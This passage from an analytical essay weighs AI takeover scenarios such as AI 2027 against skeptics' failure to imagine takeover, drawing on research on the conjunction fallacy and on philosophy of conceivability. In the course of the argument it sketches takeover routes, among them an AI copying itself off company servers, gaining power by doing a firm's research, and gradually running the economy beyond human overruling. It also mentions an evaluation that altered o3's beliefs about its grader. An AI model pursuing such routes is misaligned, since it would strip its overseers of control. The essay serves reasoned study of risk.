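Someone who has failed to imagine a takeover has no detailed story, so the conjunction fallacy can't have misled them. This seems to give the skeptic an advantage, though on one reading the forecasting results partly offset it.

Each student saw only one version of the flood question. Students who read about an earthquake may not have considered that cause before, and may have sensibly raised their estimates. In that case 3.1 percent could be reasonable, and the 2.2 percent from students who hadn't thought of earthquakes would be too low. A flood from any cause is at least as probable as a flood from an earthquake, so the two averages are inconsistent. But the experiment can't show which group was further off, because nobody knows the correct probability. Tversky and Kahneman described the earthquake as a reminder of how a devastating flood could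 come about.

This reading doesn't work for Linda, because the students there saw both statements together, so neither told them anything they lacked when judging the other. The forecasters probably overestimated the conjunction because it named a cause and underestimated the bare outcome because it didn't. If so, the forecasting experiment that skeptics can cite against *AI 2027* is also some evidence against a low estimate from someone who has never thought of a route to takeover.

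Which error is worse depends on the reader. Someone who already knows a dozen proposed routes to takeover gets no new information from a thirteenth, so if *AI 2027* frightens them, the conjunction fallacy is a likely reason. But someone who has always pictured a takeover as a war with robots could learn something from the idea that an AI might gain power by doing a company's research for it.

### Many routes to the same outcome

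Risk proponents have a standard reply to the ten-step calculation. A story illustrates one route, so its low probability puts no upper limit on the probability of a takeover. If there were ten separate routes, each with an 11 percent chance, and they were independent of one another, the chance that at least one would happen is

1 − (1 − 0.11)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69

or about 69 percent.

The logic is right, but assuming the routes are independent is far too generous. Takeover stories tend to share steps, and a takeover by any of these routes can't be more probable than a step they all share. If every route requires an AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, and that has a 5 percent chance, then a takeover has at most a 5 percent chance, however many routes there are. So to argue for a high probability, a risk proponent needs reasons to think the shared steps are likely, not just more stories.

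Ng's calculation for the Senate began with such a step, an AI picking a goal that involves wiping out humanity, and his estimate for the whole scenario can't be higher than his low estimate for that step. But he described the step more narrowly than he needed to. The parcel-delivering AI never picks a goal about humanity, yet people still get in its way. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two main pathways to extinction in the literature. In one, an AI pursues goals that conflict with human interests. In the other, people misuse AI or cause an accident with it, for instance by making a biological weapon. The second isn't a takeover, but it could also lead to extinction, so an estimate for one pathway doesn't cover the total risk.

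Tversky and Kahneman warned in 1983 that thinking in scenarios favors an outcome that comes from a sequence of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. People can imagine the plan's success as one coherent story, but its failure is spread across many small stories, none of which seems worth telling.

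An AI takeover attempt would be a plan, which is partly a reason to expect takeover stories to mislead. But keeping AI safe is also a plan. Ng's airplane comparison describes a sequence of likely steps that could fail in many ways, each improbable.

Suppose there were 50 independent ways for AI safety to fail catastrophically, each with a 1 percent chance. A careful skeptic could consider them one at a time, correctly judge each to be very unlikely, and report that there was no plausible path to disaster. Yet the chance that at least one would happen is about 40 percent. The numbers are invented, and assuming independence probably makes that figure too high. The skeptic's mistake would be to judge each path separately and never combine the probabilities. A poor imagination makes this worse, because any path the skeptic doesn't think of is treated as having no chance of happening.

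A skeptic can fairly reply that a takeover attempt could also fail in many ways. Somebody might notice a strange bank transfer, or two copies of the AI might disagree. Stories in which the AI wins have to leave most of these out. So the point about neglected possibilities doesn't favor either side by itself, but it does make the lack of a single convincing path weaker evidence against takeover than it seems.

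Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set bounds on its probability, but they objected to using them as the main way of estimating that probability. Yudkowsky and Soares's story mostly keeps to the uses they accepted. *AI 2027* goes further because it puts dates on events, although its authors treated the story as one path among many.

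### Imagining makes an event seem likelier

Apart from its detail, a story can mislead because merely picturing an event seems to raise people's estimate of how likely it is. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election before it took place. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season more often predicted that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of its record did not differ.

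Carter won, so the students who had imagined his victory made more accurate forecasts. They deserve no credit for that, because Carroll had told them what to imagine. The instruction gave them no evidence about the election, but it still changed their forecasts. This is a strong reason for a discount. Someone who reads *AI 2027* may become more worried just because they spent an afternoon imagining the events it describes.

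Carroll had some students explain the event as well as imagine it, but this made no difference. He concluded that people were using the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Derek Koehler's review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) proposed another explanation. To imagine that a claim is true, people temporarily assume it and check how well it accounts for what they know. Meanwhile, they neglect the alternatives, and some of the resulting confidence remains afterward.

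On Koehler's account, any task that makes people treat a claim as true should raise their confidence in it. This applies to imagining that engineers will make AI safe step by step as well as to imagining a disaster. A skeptic who discounts takeover stories for this reason should apply the same discount to optimistic ones.

Frightening stories may also raise perceived risk through emotion. *The Affective Bases of Risk Perception* (Sobkow, Traczyk and Zaleskiewicz, 2016) found that people who imagined the bad consequences of a risk felt worse and rated the risk higher than a control group did. In *Affect-Laden Imagery and Risk Taking* (2015), people with more vivid images reported more stress, and their blood pressure changed while they were imagining. A takeover story that ends with everyone dead is likely to provoke this kind of response.

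A vivid scenario can also make an estimate more accurate by raising it. Bulley and Schacter (2021), in *Risks, real and imagined*, discussed a study from the coronavirus pandemic in which older adults imagined a personalized case of the disease spreading. Imagining this raised their sense of the risk and led them to look for more information about it. Older adults were in great danger from the virus, so those who had underestimated the risk became more accurate. Whether a vivid story about AI takeover corrects people or misleads them depends on how high the risk is, which is what the two sides disagree about.

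The effect also has limits. In the experiment reported in *A Terrible Future* (2019), people who imagined a terrorist attack abroad did not rate terrorism as riskier than a control group did. One proposed explanation is that everyone already has vivid images of terrorist attacks from the news. People who grew up with films about killer robots may likewise already have vivid images of AI takeover, in which case one more story will have little effect on them. Repeatedly imagining how a past event might have turned out differently can even make the alternative seem less plausible, according to earlier work that Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard (2017) describe.

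### When imagining is hard

The people in all of these experiments succeed in imagining something, but the important case for the skeptic's position is a person who tries and struggles. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues asked what happens when an event can be imagined only with great difficulty, or not at all.

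In one experiment, 120 female students at Arizona State University read about Hyposcenia-B, a made-up disease that they were told was becoming common on campus. Half read that it causes low energy, muscle aches and severe headaches, which are easy to imagine. The other half read that it causes a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. Within each half, some students only read the description, while others also had to imagine a three-week bout of the disease. All of them then judged how likely they were to catch it.

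Compared with students who only read about the disease, those who imagined the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it, and those who tried to imagine the hard symptoms thought they were less likely to. Among students who only read, it made little difference which symptoms they saw. So the difficulty of imagining the hard symptoms, rather than the description of them, made students less worried.

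This is the most direct evidence that failing to imagine something deserves a discount too. An inflamed liver is hard to picture because livers are out of sight, but that doesn't affect how many students will get one. A data center forming a plan is also hard to picture, because the planning isn't visible from outside. A skeptic who tries and fails to imagine AI takeover may become more confident that it won't happen, even if the reason they failed has no bearing on the risk.

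The comparison isn't perfect, because someone who can't find a causal path has learned a little more than someone who can't form a picture. The students could easily conceive of having an inflamed liver and had trouble only with picturing it from the inside, while Ng couldn't see which events would lead to extinction.

The evidence is also thin. When later researchers repeated the experiment with undergraduates, imagining the symptoms again changed how vulnerable the students felt to the invented disease. For AIDS, a real disease the researchers added, imagining the symptoms still changed how vulnerable students felt, but how easy the symptoms were to imagine made no difference. Perhaps the students already knew enough about AIDS not to rely on how hard it was to picture. AI takeover resembles the invented disease in that nobody has ever seen a case of either. There seems to be no large preregistered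 replication of the result for hard-to-imagine symptoms, and the finding that imagining an event raises its judged likelihood has much more support.

Research on memory suggests a similar effect. In 1991, psychologists asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively. Those who recalled twelve had more evidence of their assertiveness, but they rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled six. They seem to have taken the difficulty of finding twelve examples as a sign that they weren't very assertive. Other researchers have found that people asked to recall many of their own risky habits judge their risk to be lower than people asked to recall only a few. If this carries over to AI, asking a skeptic for twelve ways that AI could take over might leave them less worried than asking for three.

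Difficulty in thinking of examples sometimes lowers people's estimates, but this effect may not carry over to every case. In *How do People Judge Risk?*, Efendić (2021) asked 143 people to think of fewer or more people in their social circle who had died. Those who thought of more deaths gave higher estimates of mortality, as one would expect if they attended to the examples and ignored the effort of recalling them.

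In the 1991 research, the effect also disappeared when people had another explanation for why recalling was hard. So a skeptic can ask what else might explain the difficulty of imagining AI takeover before treating "I can't see how" as a sign that it is unlikely. Someone who knows nothing about computer security will find it hard to think of ways for an AI to escape from a company's servers, however many there are.

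Children show the same tendency in a purer form. In 2007 the psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked children aged four, six and eight, along with adults, whether strange events could happen in real life. Some were impossible, such as walking through a wall, and others were merely improbable, such as finding an alligator under the bed. Young children tended to say that the improbable events were impossible too. Shtulman and Carey suggested that when children can't imagine how an event could happen, such as how an alligator could get into the house, they mistake this for evidence that it couldn't.

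Older children and adults did better, perhaps because they know more about how things happen, such as that some people keep exotic pets and that pets escape. Adults have no comparable knowledge to draw on when they reason about advanced AI. The study shows how natural it is to go from "I can't think how" to "it can't happen". Skeptics don't necessarily make that mistake, and Ng explicitly allows that extinction could happen. But a person could make a milder version of it by going from "I can't think how" to "the chance is one in ten million".

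### Science fiction

Many skeptics share Ng's view that extinction warnings are closer to science fiction than to science. Eryk Salvaggio (2025), an artist and researcher who works with AI, argues in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* that warnings of existential risk persuade lawmakers and journalists because they confirm beliefs shaped by decades of science fiction, from the play *R.U.R.* to the film *Her*. He writes that speculation is "bound only by the limits of the imagination", so people who want to prevent harm should work out which harms are most likely.

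In *R.U.R.*, the 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rebel and exterminate humanity. Audiences have been watching versions of this story for a century, so AI takeover comes to mind easily for reasons unrelated to whether it will happen. Anyone who judges its likelihood by how easily they can imagine it will overestimate it. Recognizing the story's influence doesn't show that takeover won't happen, but it does remove one bad reason for believing that it will.

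Fiction can also make the real danger harder to imagine. Films need a recognizable villain, a motive the audience can follow, and a fight that people might win. A takeover in which AI systems gradually run more of the economy until nobody can overrule them would make a dull film. Someone who has learned about takeover from films may picture robots that hate humans and rightly find the idea ridiculous. Their failure to imagine the film version is little evidence about other versions. LeCun's argument that machines won't crave domination works well against the robot revolt in *R.U.R.*, but much less well against an AI that takes control as a means to an ordinary goal, such as delivering parcels on time.

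Salvaggio also writes that believers at conferences made him feel that his doubts were a limit of his own imagination. He is right to resent this. Telling a skeptic to imagine harder is no better than telling a risk proponent to imagine less, because neither learns anything from it. His doubts also rested on experience. He makes art out of AI's glitches, and he found the machine fragile and "hopelessly stupid". That was evidence about the systems he used up to October 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since, so he would have to look again. But a risk proponent should answer him with evidence about what AI can do, not with claims about his imagination.

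### Stories that nobody can test

Another common complaint is that takeover scenarios are speculative. In an interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She then said of a superintelligent system, "I don't believe that it wouldn't care about our values." That may be true, but it is also an untested guess about a machine that doesn't exist, so the same complaint applies to it even though it is reassuring.

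Nobody can test a whole takeover story before it is too late to matter, but people can test parts of one. *AI 2027* made dated predictions, some of which people have already graded. Researchers can check single steps in the lab, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did when they changed what o3 believed about its grader. Readers can also examine the reasoning. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the usual case for a rogue AI as a series of claims: that people can't specify exactly what they want, that almost any goal gives an AI reason to preserve itself and gather resources, that its abilities may grow very fast, that it will resist correction, and that people won't be able to overpower it. A critic can dispute any of these claims without having an opinion about Sable or Agent-4.

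A failure to imagine takeover is harder to test than a story about it. Readers of a story can point to the step they find absurd. When someone says they see no plausible path, other people can't tell how long they looked, which paths they considered or why they gave up. Another year without a takeover wouldn't settle the matter either, since it would fit both the skeptic's view and that of most risk proponents, who expect the danger to come from systems more capable than today's.

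A skeptic can fix much of this by writing down their search. Ng did this for the Senate, so his critics can say exactly where they disagree. The estimate then rests on more than a failure to imagine, and people can judge it by its reasons.

The reasons for discounting takeover stories therefore carry over to failures to imagine a takeover to different degrees:

| Reason to discount a takeover story | Does it also weaken a failure to imagine one? |
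|---|---|
| Detail makes a story more convincing but less probable | No, because there is no story. But people who judge routes one at a time tend to underestimate an outcome that many unlikely routes could produce. |
| Imagining an event makes it seem likelier | Yes, in reverse. Trying to imagine something difficult can make it seem less likely, though the evidence for this is much thinner. |
| Frightening images raise people's sense of risk | Not directly. The experiments compared people who imagined something bad with control groups, and did not test people who tried and failed. |
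| The stories draw on fiction | Partly. Fiction makes some kinds of takeover easy to imagine and may hide others, so a person may have rejected only the film version. |
| Nobody can test the stories in advance | Yes, and more strongly, unless the skeptic says which routes they considered and where each one fails. |

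## Whether conceiving counts for more than failing to conceive

Psychology gives reasons to distrust both a vivid story of AI takeover and a failure to imagine one. But many philosophers think that conceiving of something is decent evidence that it is possible, while failing to conceive of it is poor evidence that it is impossible. If they are right, the parity argument favors skeptics too much, because a failure to imagine takeover deserves a larger discount than a takeover story does.

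### Why success might count for more

Gregory (2004), in *Imagining Possibilities*, believes that there could have been butterflies with golden wings because he managed to imagine some. One coherent case is enough, since something is possible if there is at least one way for it to happen. Someone who tries to imagine golden wings and fails has learned only that they didn't find such a case.

Steffensen (2015), in *Conceivability and the Epistemology of Modality*, collects the reasons philosophers usually give why people fail to conceive of things. A person may be tired, drugged or having a dull moment, and someone more able might succeed. There may also be possible things that no human can conceive. On Yablo's account, to conceive of something is to have it appear possible, much as seeing a cup makes it appear that there is a cup. But when people fail to conceive of something, it seems that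 nothing appears to them at all.

Calling something impossible is also a much stronger claim than calling it possible, because it means the thing happens in no possible situation, rather than in at least one. Gregory therefore thinks impossibility should be harder to justify. For example, people can't imagine a world with hundreds of dimensions, but the limits of the human mind are enough to explain this, even if such a world is possible. Traynor (2021), in *Beyond the limits of imagination*, argues that people can infer that some things are possible even when they have no way of picturing them.

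Still, Gregory doesn't think that being able to imagine something is enough to show that it is possible. Children can imagine the sun and the wind competing to get a man's coat off, as they do in a children's story, even though this is impossible. So he sets a stricter test. He calls a claim unshakeably imaginable if a person can imagine it and would still be able to under every true supposition about how things actually are. (He leaves out suppositions that are themselves about what is possible, and truths that nobody could have discovered.) For example, a colleague of Clark Kent's might imagine Superman outliving Clark, but she can't do so while supposing that Clark is Superman, because she would have to imagine someone outliving himself. Gregory argues that every claim that passes this test is possible, if people could have found out whether it is true.

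Nobody can run the whole test, because there are too many truths. In practice a person makes one relevant supposition after another, finds that the claim stays imaginable, and eventually infers that it always will. That inference can be wrong if they stop too early or have false beliefs about the world.

Gregory is concerned with possibility in the broadest sense, but readers can do something similar with a takeover story. Someone might easily imagine an AI copying itself onto thousands of home computers, but no longer be able to imagine it after learning how much memory the AI needs and how slowly home computers would pass data to one another. A story that someone can still imagine after learning many such facts is better evidence than one imagined without knowing any of them.

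### People at the antipodes

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that what people can conceive depends on the history of their minds. He wrote that even highly educated people once could not believe that anyone lived at the antipodes, the places on the opposite side of the Earth. They had seen things fall downward all their lives, and they could not conceive of gravity holding people to what seemed to be the underside of the Earth. Later generations found this easy to conceive, although the antipodes had not changed, so the earlier failure can't have been much evidence about them.

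Mill explained such failures by habit. If two things always go together in someone's experience, that person finds it hard to think of them apart, and may eventually become unable to. Theories can have the same effect, because someone who has spent years explaining the facts by one set of principles will find any other arrangement of them unnatural. So expertise can narrow what a person can conceive, on both sides of the AI debate. An engineer who has always treated software as a tool may struggle to conceive of software that people can't control, and a researcher who has spent twenty years on how AI could go wrong may struggle just as much to conceive of an AI that doesn't.

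But a habit of thought can also rest on a great deal of evidence. People can't conceive of two straight lines enclosing a space, and Mill traced this to experience too, since almost every moment of life confirms that straight lines which have crossed keep moving apart. A failure to conceive of something therefore deserves about as much weight as the experience behind it. People who scoffed at the antipodes had experienced only one side of the planet. People who can't conceive of a machine wanting anything may have used machines all their lives, but mostly cars, toasters and spreadsheets, which provide little evidence about AI agents.

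Mill's view doesn't by itself give conceiving something more weight than failing to conceive it, because habit also makes some things too easy to conceive. A century of robot films may have done this for AI takeover.

### Steffensen's replies

Philosophers have written a great deal about whether conceivability is a guide to possibility, but very little about whether inconceivability is a guide to impossibility. Steffensen thinks they have dismissed the second idea too quickly, partly because they confuse two versions of it. On the strong version, whatever people can't conceive is impossible. On the weak version, failing to conceive of something is only evidence that it is impossible. A tired philosopher may fail to conceive of something possible, and people once couldn't conceive of the antipodes. Any one such case refutes the strong version, but the weak version can survive many of them.

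Failing to conceive of something can be evidence that it is impossible, even if people fail to conceive of a large share of what is possible. Suppose that someone can conceive of only 60 out of 100 possible things, and of 5 out of 100 impossible ones. They fail to conceive of 40 possible things and 95 impossible ones, so about 70 percent of what they fail to conceive of is impossible. The figure would be lower if possible things greatly outnumbered impossible ones, as the philosopher Peter Murphy has argued they do.

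Some of the counterexamples may not be genuine either. Gregory says that he can't imagine parallel lines meeting, although they can meet. Steffensen suggests that Gregory may be imagining only the lines of ordinary school geometry, which can't meet. In other cases, people may say they can't conceive of something when they are unwilling to, for example because they find it morally repugnant.

Steffensen's best reply is to the claim that one success at conceiving is enough to settle whether something is possible, while no failure ever is. If conceiving is a good guide to possibility only when it would survive every relevant truth, as Gregory holds, then no single success settles the matter, since a truth that nobody has considered might still undo it. Failures are then in the better position, because a single truth can be enough to prevent conceiving. Once Clark's colleague learns that he is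 Superman, she can no longer conceive of Superman outliving him.

This helps only those who can name the truth that stops them from conceiving of a takeover. Ng comes close when he tells the Senate that there are safeguards around nuclear weapons. If those safeguards were perfect, nobody could coherently conceive of a rogue AI launching the missiles, but people could still conceive of it using a virus. He also says he sees no plausible path to extinction, but he names no truth that rules out every path.

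Steffensen has two answers to the complaint that nothing appears to a person who fails to conceive of something. He says that evidence from failure doesn't have to work like eyesight, and he also doubts that nothing appears. Someone who repeatedly tries to conceive of a situation in which one plus one is three may well find that it looks impossible.

### The possibility bias

Gregory's point about strength remains, and it reflects a common habit in philosophy. In *The Possibility Bias is not Justified*, Kimpton-Nye (2024) observes that philosophers demand a lot of argument for the claim that something is necessary or impossible, but very little for the claim that it is merely possible. For example, it took a great deal of work to persuade them that water is necessarily H₂O, yet some of them assert with hardly any argument that there could be zombies, creatures physically identical to people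 but without conscious experience. Kimpton-Nye calls this habit the possibility bias and argues that none of the usual defenses justifies it.

One defense of giving conceiving more weight comes from David Hume, who pointed out that nobody observes that one event *must* follow another. But nobody observes unrealized possibilities either. Someone who watches one billiard ball strike another sees the second ball roll away, but doesn't see that it could have moved in a loop instead. Robert Nozick offered an evolutionary argument. Our ancestors needed to be right about the actual world and gained nothing from being right about other possible ones, so failing to imagine an exception to a claim is a poor reason to think the claim necessary. Kimpton-Nye replies that this argument gives people just as much reason to distrust their successes at imagining.

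The defense from strength is that possibility is easier to establish because whatever actually happens must be possible. Seeing a black swan proves that there can be black swans, but no observation proves that there must be. Kimpton-Nye accepts this but replies that most philosophical disputes are about whether something that is *not* the case could have been, which observing the actual world can't settle. He also grants that mathematics may be an exception to the bias, since a computer can check that a theorem follows from some axioms, but no computer test can show in general that a set of axioms is consistent.

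The remaining argument relies on the difference between "at least one" and "all", and Kimpton-Nye turns it around. Saying that something false could have been true commits someone to at least one possible world besides our own, whereas saying that a truth is necessary doesn't commit them to any other worlds. So perhaps claims of possibility should carry the heavier burden. This is his weakest point, because it matters only to people who worry about how many possible worlds they have to believe in, and he presents it as a suggestion.

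His other replies are stronger objections to the argument that one coherent case is enough. It takes only one black swan to refute "all swans are white", but it has to be a real one. Someone who makes the argument treats an imagined case as if it had been found. Anyone who reasons from "I can conceive of it" to "it is possible" is trusting their imagination, as is anyone who reasons from "I can't conceive of it" to "it isn't possible".

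The difference in strength also disappears when the dispute is about probability, because "a takeover has a substantial chance of happening" and "a takeover has almost no chance of happening" are equally definite claims about the same number. A coherent takeover story refutes only the claim that takeover is impossible, which Ng doesn't make.

### When a failure is evidence

Steffensen describes three ways in which failing to conceive of something can support the belief that it is impossible. Each has different requirements, and merely being unable to see how something could happen may not meet any of them.

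One is a thorough search. In an example from the philosopher Bob Hale, a detective examines a window after a burglary, finds no sign of a forced entry, and concludes that the burglar didn't come in that way. Her reasoning is good if a burglar would have left marks and if she would have noticed them. Likewise, a person can go from "I can't conceive of it" to "it is impossible" on two assumptions:

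- If it were possible, it would be conceivable.
- If it were conceivable, I would have managed to conceive of it.

The second assumption closely resembles a condition that the philosopher Stephen Wykstra made well known in debates about God and evil. A careful search makes it more believable, because someone who has tried repeatedly and in different ways probably didn't fail just because they were tired. But a careful search doesn't support the first assumption. However long the people who rejected the antipodes had searched, they would still have lacked the idea of gravity pulling toward the center of the Earth.

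The way an attempt to imagine something fails can also be evidence. Someone can picture a square and a circle separately, but when they try to merge the two, they lose either the corners or the roundness. A well-known drawing of a fork seems to have three prongs at one end and two at the other. It looks like an object until one examines its parts and finds that the middle prong isn't attached to anything. In both cases the person can point to what went wrong. A skeptic who could show that two events in *AI 2027* can't both occur in the same history would have a much better objection than that the story is hard to believe.

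The third kind is inference to the best explanation, which Steffensen takes from Gregory. People who correctly suppose that Venus and Mars are different planets can't imagine Venus being Mars. Human weakness doesn't explain this very well, because it is hard to make sense of *any* being that could imagine it. The best explanation is that Venus couldn't have been Mars. But human weakness does explain well why we can't imagine a world with hundreds of dimensions, so our failure to imagine one is little evidence about whether it is possible.

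Gregory thought that inferences from failing to conceive of something were harder to justify than inferences from success. Steffensen replies that success needs an explanation too, since people might imagine something only because imagination is too permissive. He adds that failures allow a kind of experiment. If a person can conceive of something under some suppositions but not others, they have learned which suppositions matter, and can then ask whether those are true and whether they should matter.

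### Cutter's inconceivability argument

The most ambitious recent argument from a failure to conceive is about consciousness. Cutter (2023), in *The Inconceivability Argument*, aims to refute physicalism, the view that conscious experiences are nothing over and above physical processes. If physicalism is true, a pain occurs *wholly in virtue of* physical facts, in the way that a protest occurs wholly in virtue of the fact that students are picketing, marching and chanting. Slightly simplified, the argument is:

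1. It is inconceivable that an experience occurs wholly in virtue of physical facts.
2. If this is inconceivable, then no experience does occur wholly in virtue of physical facts.
3. If no experience occurs wholly in virtue of physical facts, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

Premise 3 follows almost directly from the definition of physicalism, so the argument depends on the other two.

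Cutter supports premise 1 with comparisons. Suppose some cars slow down for an accident, the cars behind them slow down too, and soon traffic has almost stopped for miles. Anyone can see how this amounts to a traffic jam. Now suppose instead that a bearded man says "abra kadabra", and that there is a traffic jam wholly in virtue of this. His words might conceivably *cause* a jam, but nobody can conceive of a jam that consists of a man saying them. Cutter finds it just as inconceivable that a lump of matter should have a vivid experience of pink wholly in virtue of being spherical. He then lets the lump's shape change over time, lets its earlier states cause its later ones, and adds whatever mathematical structure physics might describe. He thinks none of these additions makes it any easier to conceive of an experience that consists of these things, and he assumes that physics describes nothing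 else.

This step-by-step reasoning is risky because each addition can seem irrelevant even when the additions together are relevant. Someone in 1700 could have taken the same steps with life without ever seeing how matter in motion could amount to a living thing. People now know enough biology to see how it does, and one of Cutter's own examples of a conceivable case is a man who dies wholly in virtue of his heart, lungs and nervous system ceasing to function. Cutter admits that his reasoning falls well short of conclusively establishing premise 1.

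Cutter uses "inconceivable" to mean ideally inconceivable, so that even Chalmers's ideal reasoner would fail. Premise 2 would be hopeless if the word meant only that some particular person had tried and failed. The ideal reading makes premise 2 much more plausible, but it also makes premise 1 much harder to know. Cutter answers that limited people can sometimes tell what an ideal mind couldn't conceive, for instance that zero equals one. The difficulty with the spherical lump also isn't its complexity, so a better memory wouldn't help. That is convincing for a sphere, but less so for a brain with more than 80 billion neurons, because it is hard to know what would be obvious to a mind that could follow all of them at once.

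Cutter relies on two principles about what an ideal mind can conceive. Both are narrower than the claim that everything true is conceivable, since there may be basic features of the world that no mind can grasp. The first is that every physical truth is conceivable, at least in principle. The second is that if one thing holds wholly in virtue of another, and an ideal mind can conceive of both together, then it can also conceive of the one holding in virtue of the other. He knows of no plausible exception to the second outside the study of consciousness, and thinks that making an exception only for consciousness would be special pleading.

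He concludes that physicalism is false. He doesn't need to show that it is impossible, so Gregory's worry about the strength of impossibility claims doesn't apply to him directly.

### Why Cutter prefers failure to success

The better-known argument against physicalism starts with people successfully conceiving of a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious. If such a world is conceivable, it is possible, and if it is possible, the physical facts alone don't guarantee consciousness and physicalism is false.

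The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer objects to the step from conceivable to possible. Many philosophers think that particles arranged in the shape of a chair necessarily make up an object, but people can conceive of the same arrangement making up nothing. If those philosophers are right, people can conceive of something impossible, and the world without consciousness might be another example. Gregory argues that if experiences actually are physical processes, anyone who supposes so can no longer imagine the processes without the experiences. So a person would already have to know that physicalism is false to know that the unconscious world is unshakeably imaginable.

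Cutter points out that cases like Schaffer's don't undermine his own argument, because they show only that people can conceive of too much. To refute premise 2, a critic would need a case in which even an ideal mind can't conceive of something that is actually true. Many physicalists have theories about why people's concepts let them imagine experience apart from the brain, but these too explain only why people can conceive of so much. Cutter concludes that a reasonable person can accept the argument from failure and reject the argument from success, but not the other way around.

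Whether or not physicalism is false, this is a good reason to doubt that conceiving of something always counts for more than failing to. People can conceive of too much or too little, and showing that they do one doesn't show that they do the other. A skeptic who says "people can imagine almost anything" is complaining that they conceive of too much, which is a reason to distrust takeover stories. Someone who wants to discount "I can't see how" needs evidence that people conceive of too little, such as Mill's example of the antipodes.

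The skeptics' failures to conceive are not much like Cutter's, though. Cutter argues at length that more knowledge and a better memory wouldn't help, while Ng makes no such claim about his own puzzlement.

### A round square or an unfamiliar mechanism

Some skeptics can't conceive of a machine wanting anything. Their failure could be like failing to conceive of a round square, which is a contradiction, or like failing to conceive of people at the antipodes because one doesn't understand how people could live there.

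We don't need imagination to know that functional wanting is possible in a machine, because chess programs already steer toward winning. Someone who understands how a program searches through moves can see how this amounts to steering toward a win, just as they can see how slowing cars amount to a traffic jam. If they still find functional wanting in a machine inconceivable, that is evidence about their habits of thought, not about what is possible.

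Felt wanting is a harder case. When people try to picture a round square, they can say what goes wrong, because a square has corners and a circle has none. When they try to conceive of a data center that feels a craving, they find no such contradiction, but they can't explain how the data center would give rise to the craving. Andreessen's phrase "category error" implies a contradiction, so he needs to explain what about being a machine excludes feeling.

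He might answer that machines aren't alive. Someone could examine that answer with Steffensen's kind of experiment, by supposing that engineers have built the machine out of living cells and seeing whether it becomes easier to conceive of it wanting something. If it does, being alive is what matters to them, and they can ask why. Perhaps feeling requires life. But everyone has met feelings only in living things, so Mill would expect people to find it easier to conceive of the living machine wanting something whether or not feeling requires life.

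The failure to conceive of feelings in a computer is therefore probably best explained by our ignorance of how feelings arise in brains. That ignorance would make machine feelings hard to conceive of even if they were possible, so the failure is only weak evidence that they're impossible. This doesn't make them likely, and someone who has no idea how they could arise has no particular reason to expect them.

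The idea of AI dominating people also seems to contain a gap rather than a contradiction. People can conceive of AI systems, and they can conceive of losing control of a country or a company to somebody else. Skeptics say the path between the two is missing. LeCun's objective-driven AI, which would consider only plans that satisfy its guardrails, is in effect a proposal to replace the gap with a contradiction. If every powerful AI worked this way, and the guardrails ruled out every plan that led to a takeover, nobody could coherently conceive of those systems choosing to take over. But this counts against a takeover only if the supposition is true, and engineers would first have to make it true.

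### Brains made of matter

Cutter's argument that experience can't consist of physical processes applies to brains in exactly the same way as to computers. It therefore gives no special reason to think that a computer, as a physical system, can't feel anything. In one sentence, Cutter says that people can't conceive of a vivid experience of pink occurring wholly in virtue of either neurons firing in a certain pattern or parts performing certain computations.

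People do see pink and want things, so anyone who accepts the argument has to say that something besides the physical processes in the brain is involved. They might say that brain activity causes experience according to laws of nature. Cutter allows that almost anything can conceivably cause anything, so his argument is compatible with this. Or they might accept Russellian monism, the view that matter has an inner nature which physics doesn't describe and which helps to make up experience. Cutter says his argument doesn't undermine that view either.

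Neither answer rules out feelings in machines. Laws that connect experience with the activity of neurons might also connect it with similar activity in chips. And if matter has an inner nature, chips have one too, since they are made of the same kinds of particles as brains. To conclude that brains can feel and computers can't, a skeptic needs a relevant difference between them, and inconceivability doesn't supply one. Andreessen at least offers a difference when he appeals to life, which brains have and computers lack.

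A skeptic may answer that people know from their own experience that they have feelings, and that nobody has this evidence about a machine. That is a good reason to be more confident about people. But it relies on experience rather than on what we can conceive, and it counts against trusting a failure to conceive. Someone who knew everything about neurons but had never felt anything might fail to see how a brain could want coffee, and wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

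## Whether trusting one means trusting the other

The parity argument assumes that imagining a takeover and failing to imagine one rely on the same faculty. Even if they do, distrusting the successes may not require distrusting the failures. Murphy (2006), in *Reliability Connections Between Conceivability and Inconceivability*, treated this as a question that a short proof can answer. He concluded that anyone who trusts their failures to imagine something must also trust their successes, but not vice versa.

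### Murphy's proof

Suppose a person who conceives of a claim concludes that it is possible, and a person who tries and fails concludes that it is impossible. Murphy sorts the claims they would judge in this way into four groups:

| | Possible | Impossible |
|---|---|---|
| **Conceived** | *a* (right) | *b* (wrong) |
| **Not conceived** | *c* (wrong) | *d* (right) |

He calls a method reliable if it produces more true beliefs than false ones. He also counts beliefs the person would form in other circumstances, so a lucky streak doesn't make a method reliable. Conceiving is then reliable if *a* is greater than *b*, and failing to conceive is reliable if *d* is greater than *c*.

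Suppose that failing is reliable, and that there are at least as many possible claims as impossible ones, so that *a* + *c* ≥ *b* + *d*. Rearranging gives

*a* − *b* ≥ *d* − *c* > 0

so *a* is greater than *b*, and conceiving is reliable too.

The proof doesn't work in the other direction. Suppose a person considers 100 possible claims and conceives of 60 of them, and considers 50 impossible claims and conceives of 20:

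| | Possible | Impossible | Share of verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conceived** | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| **Not conceived** | 40 | 30 | 43% |

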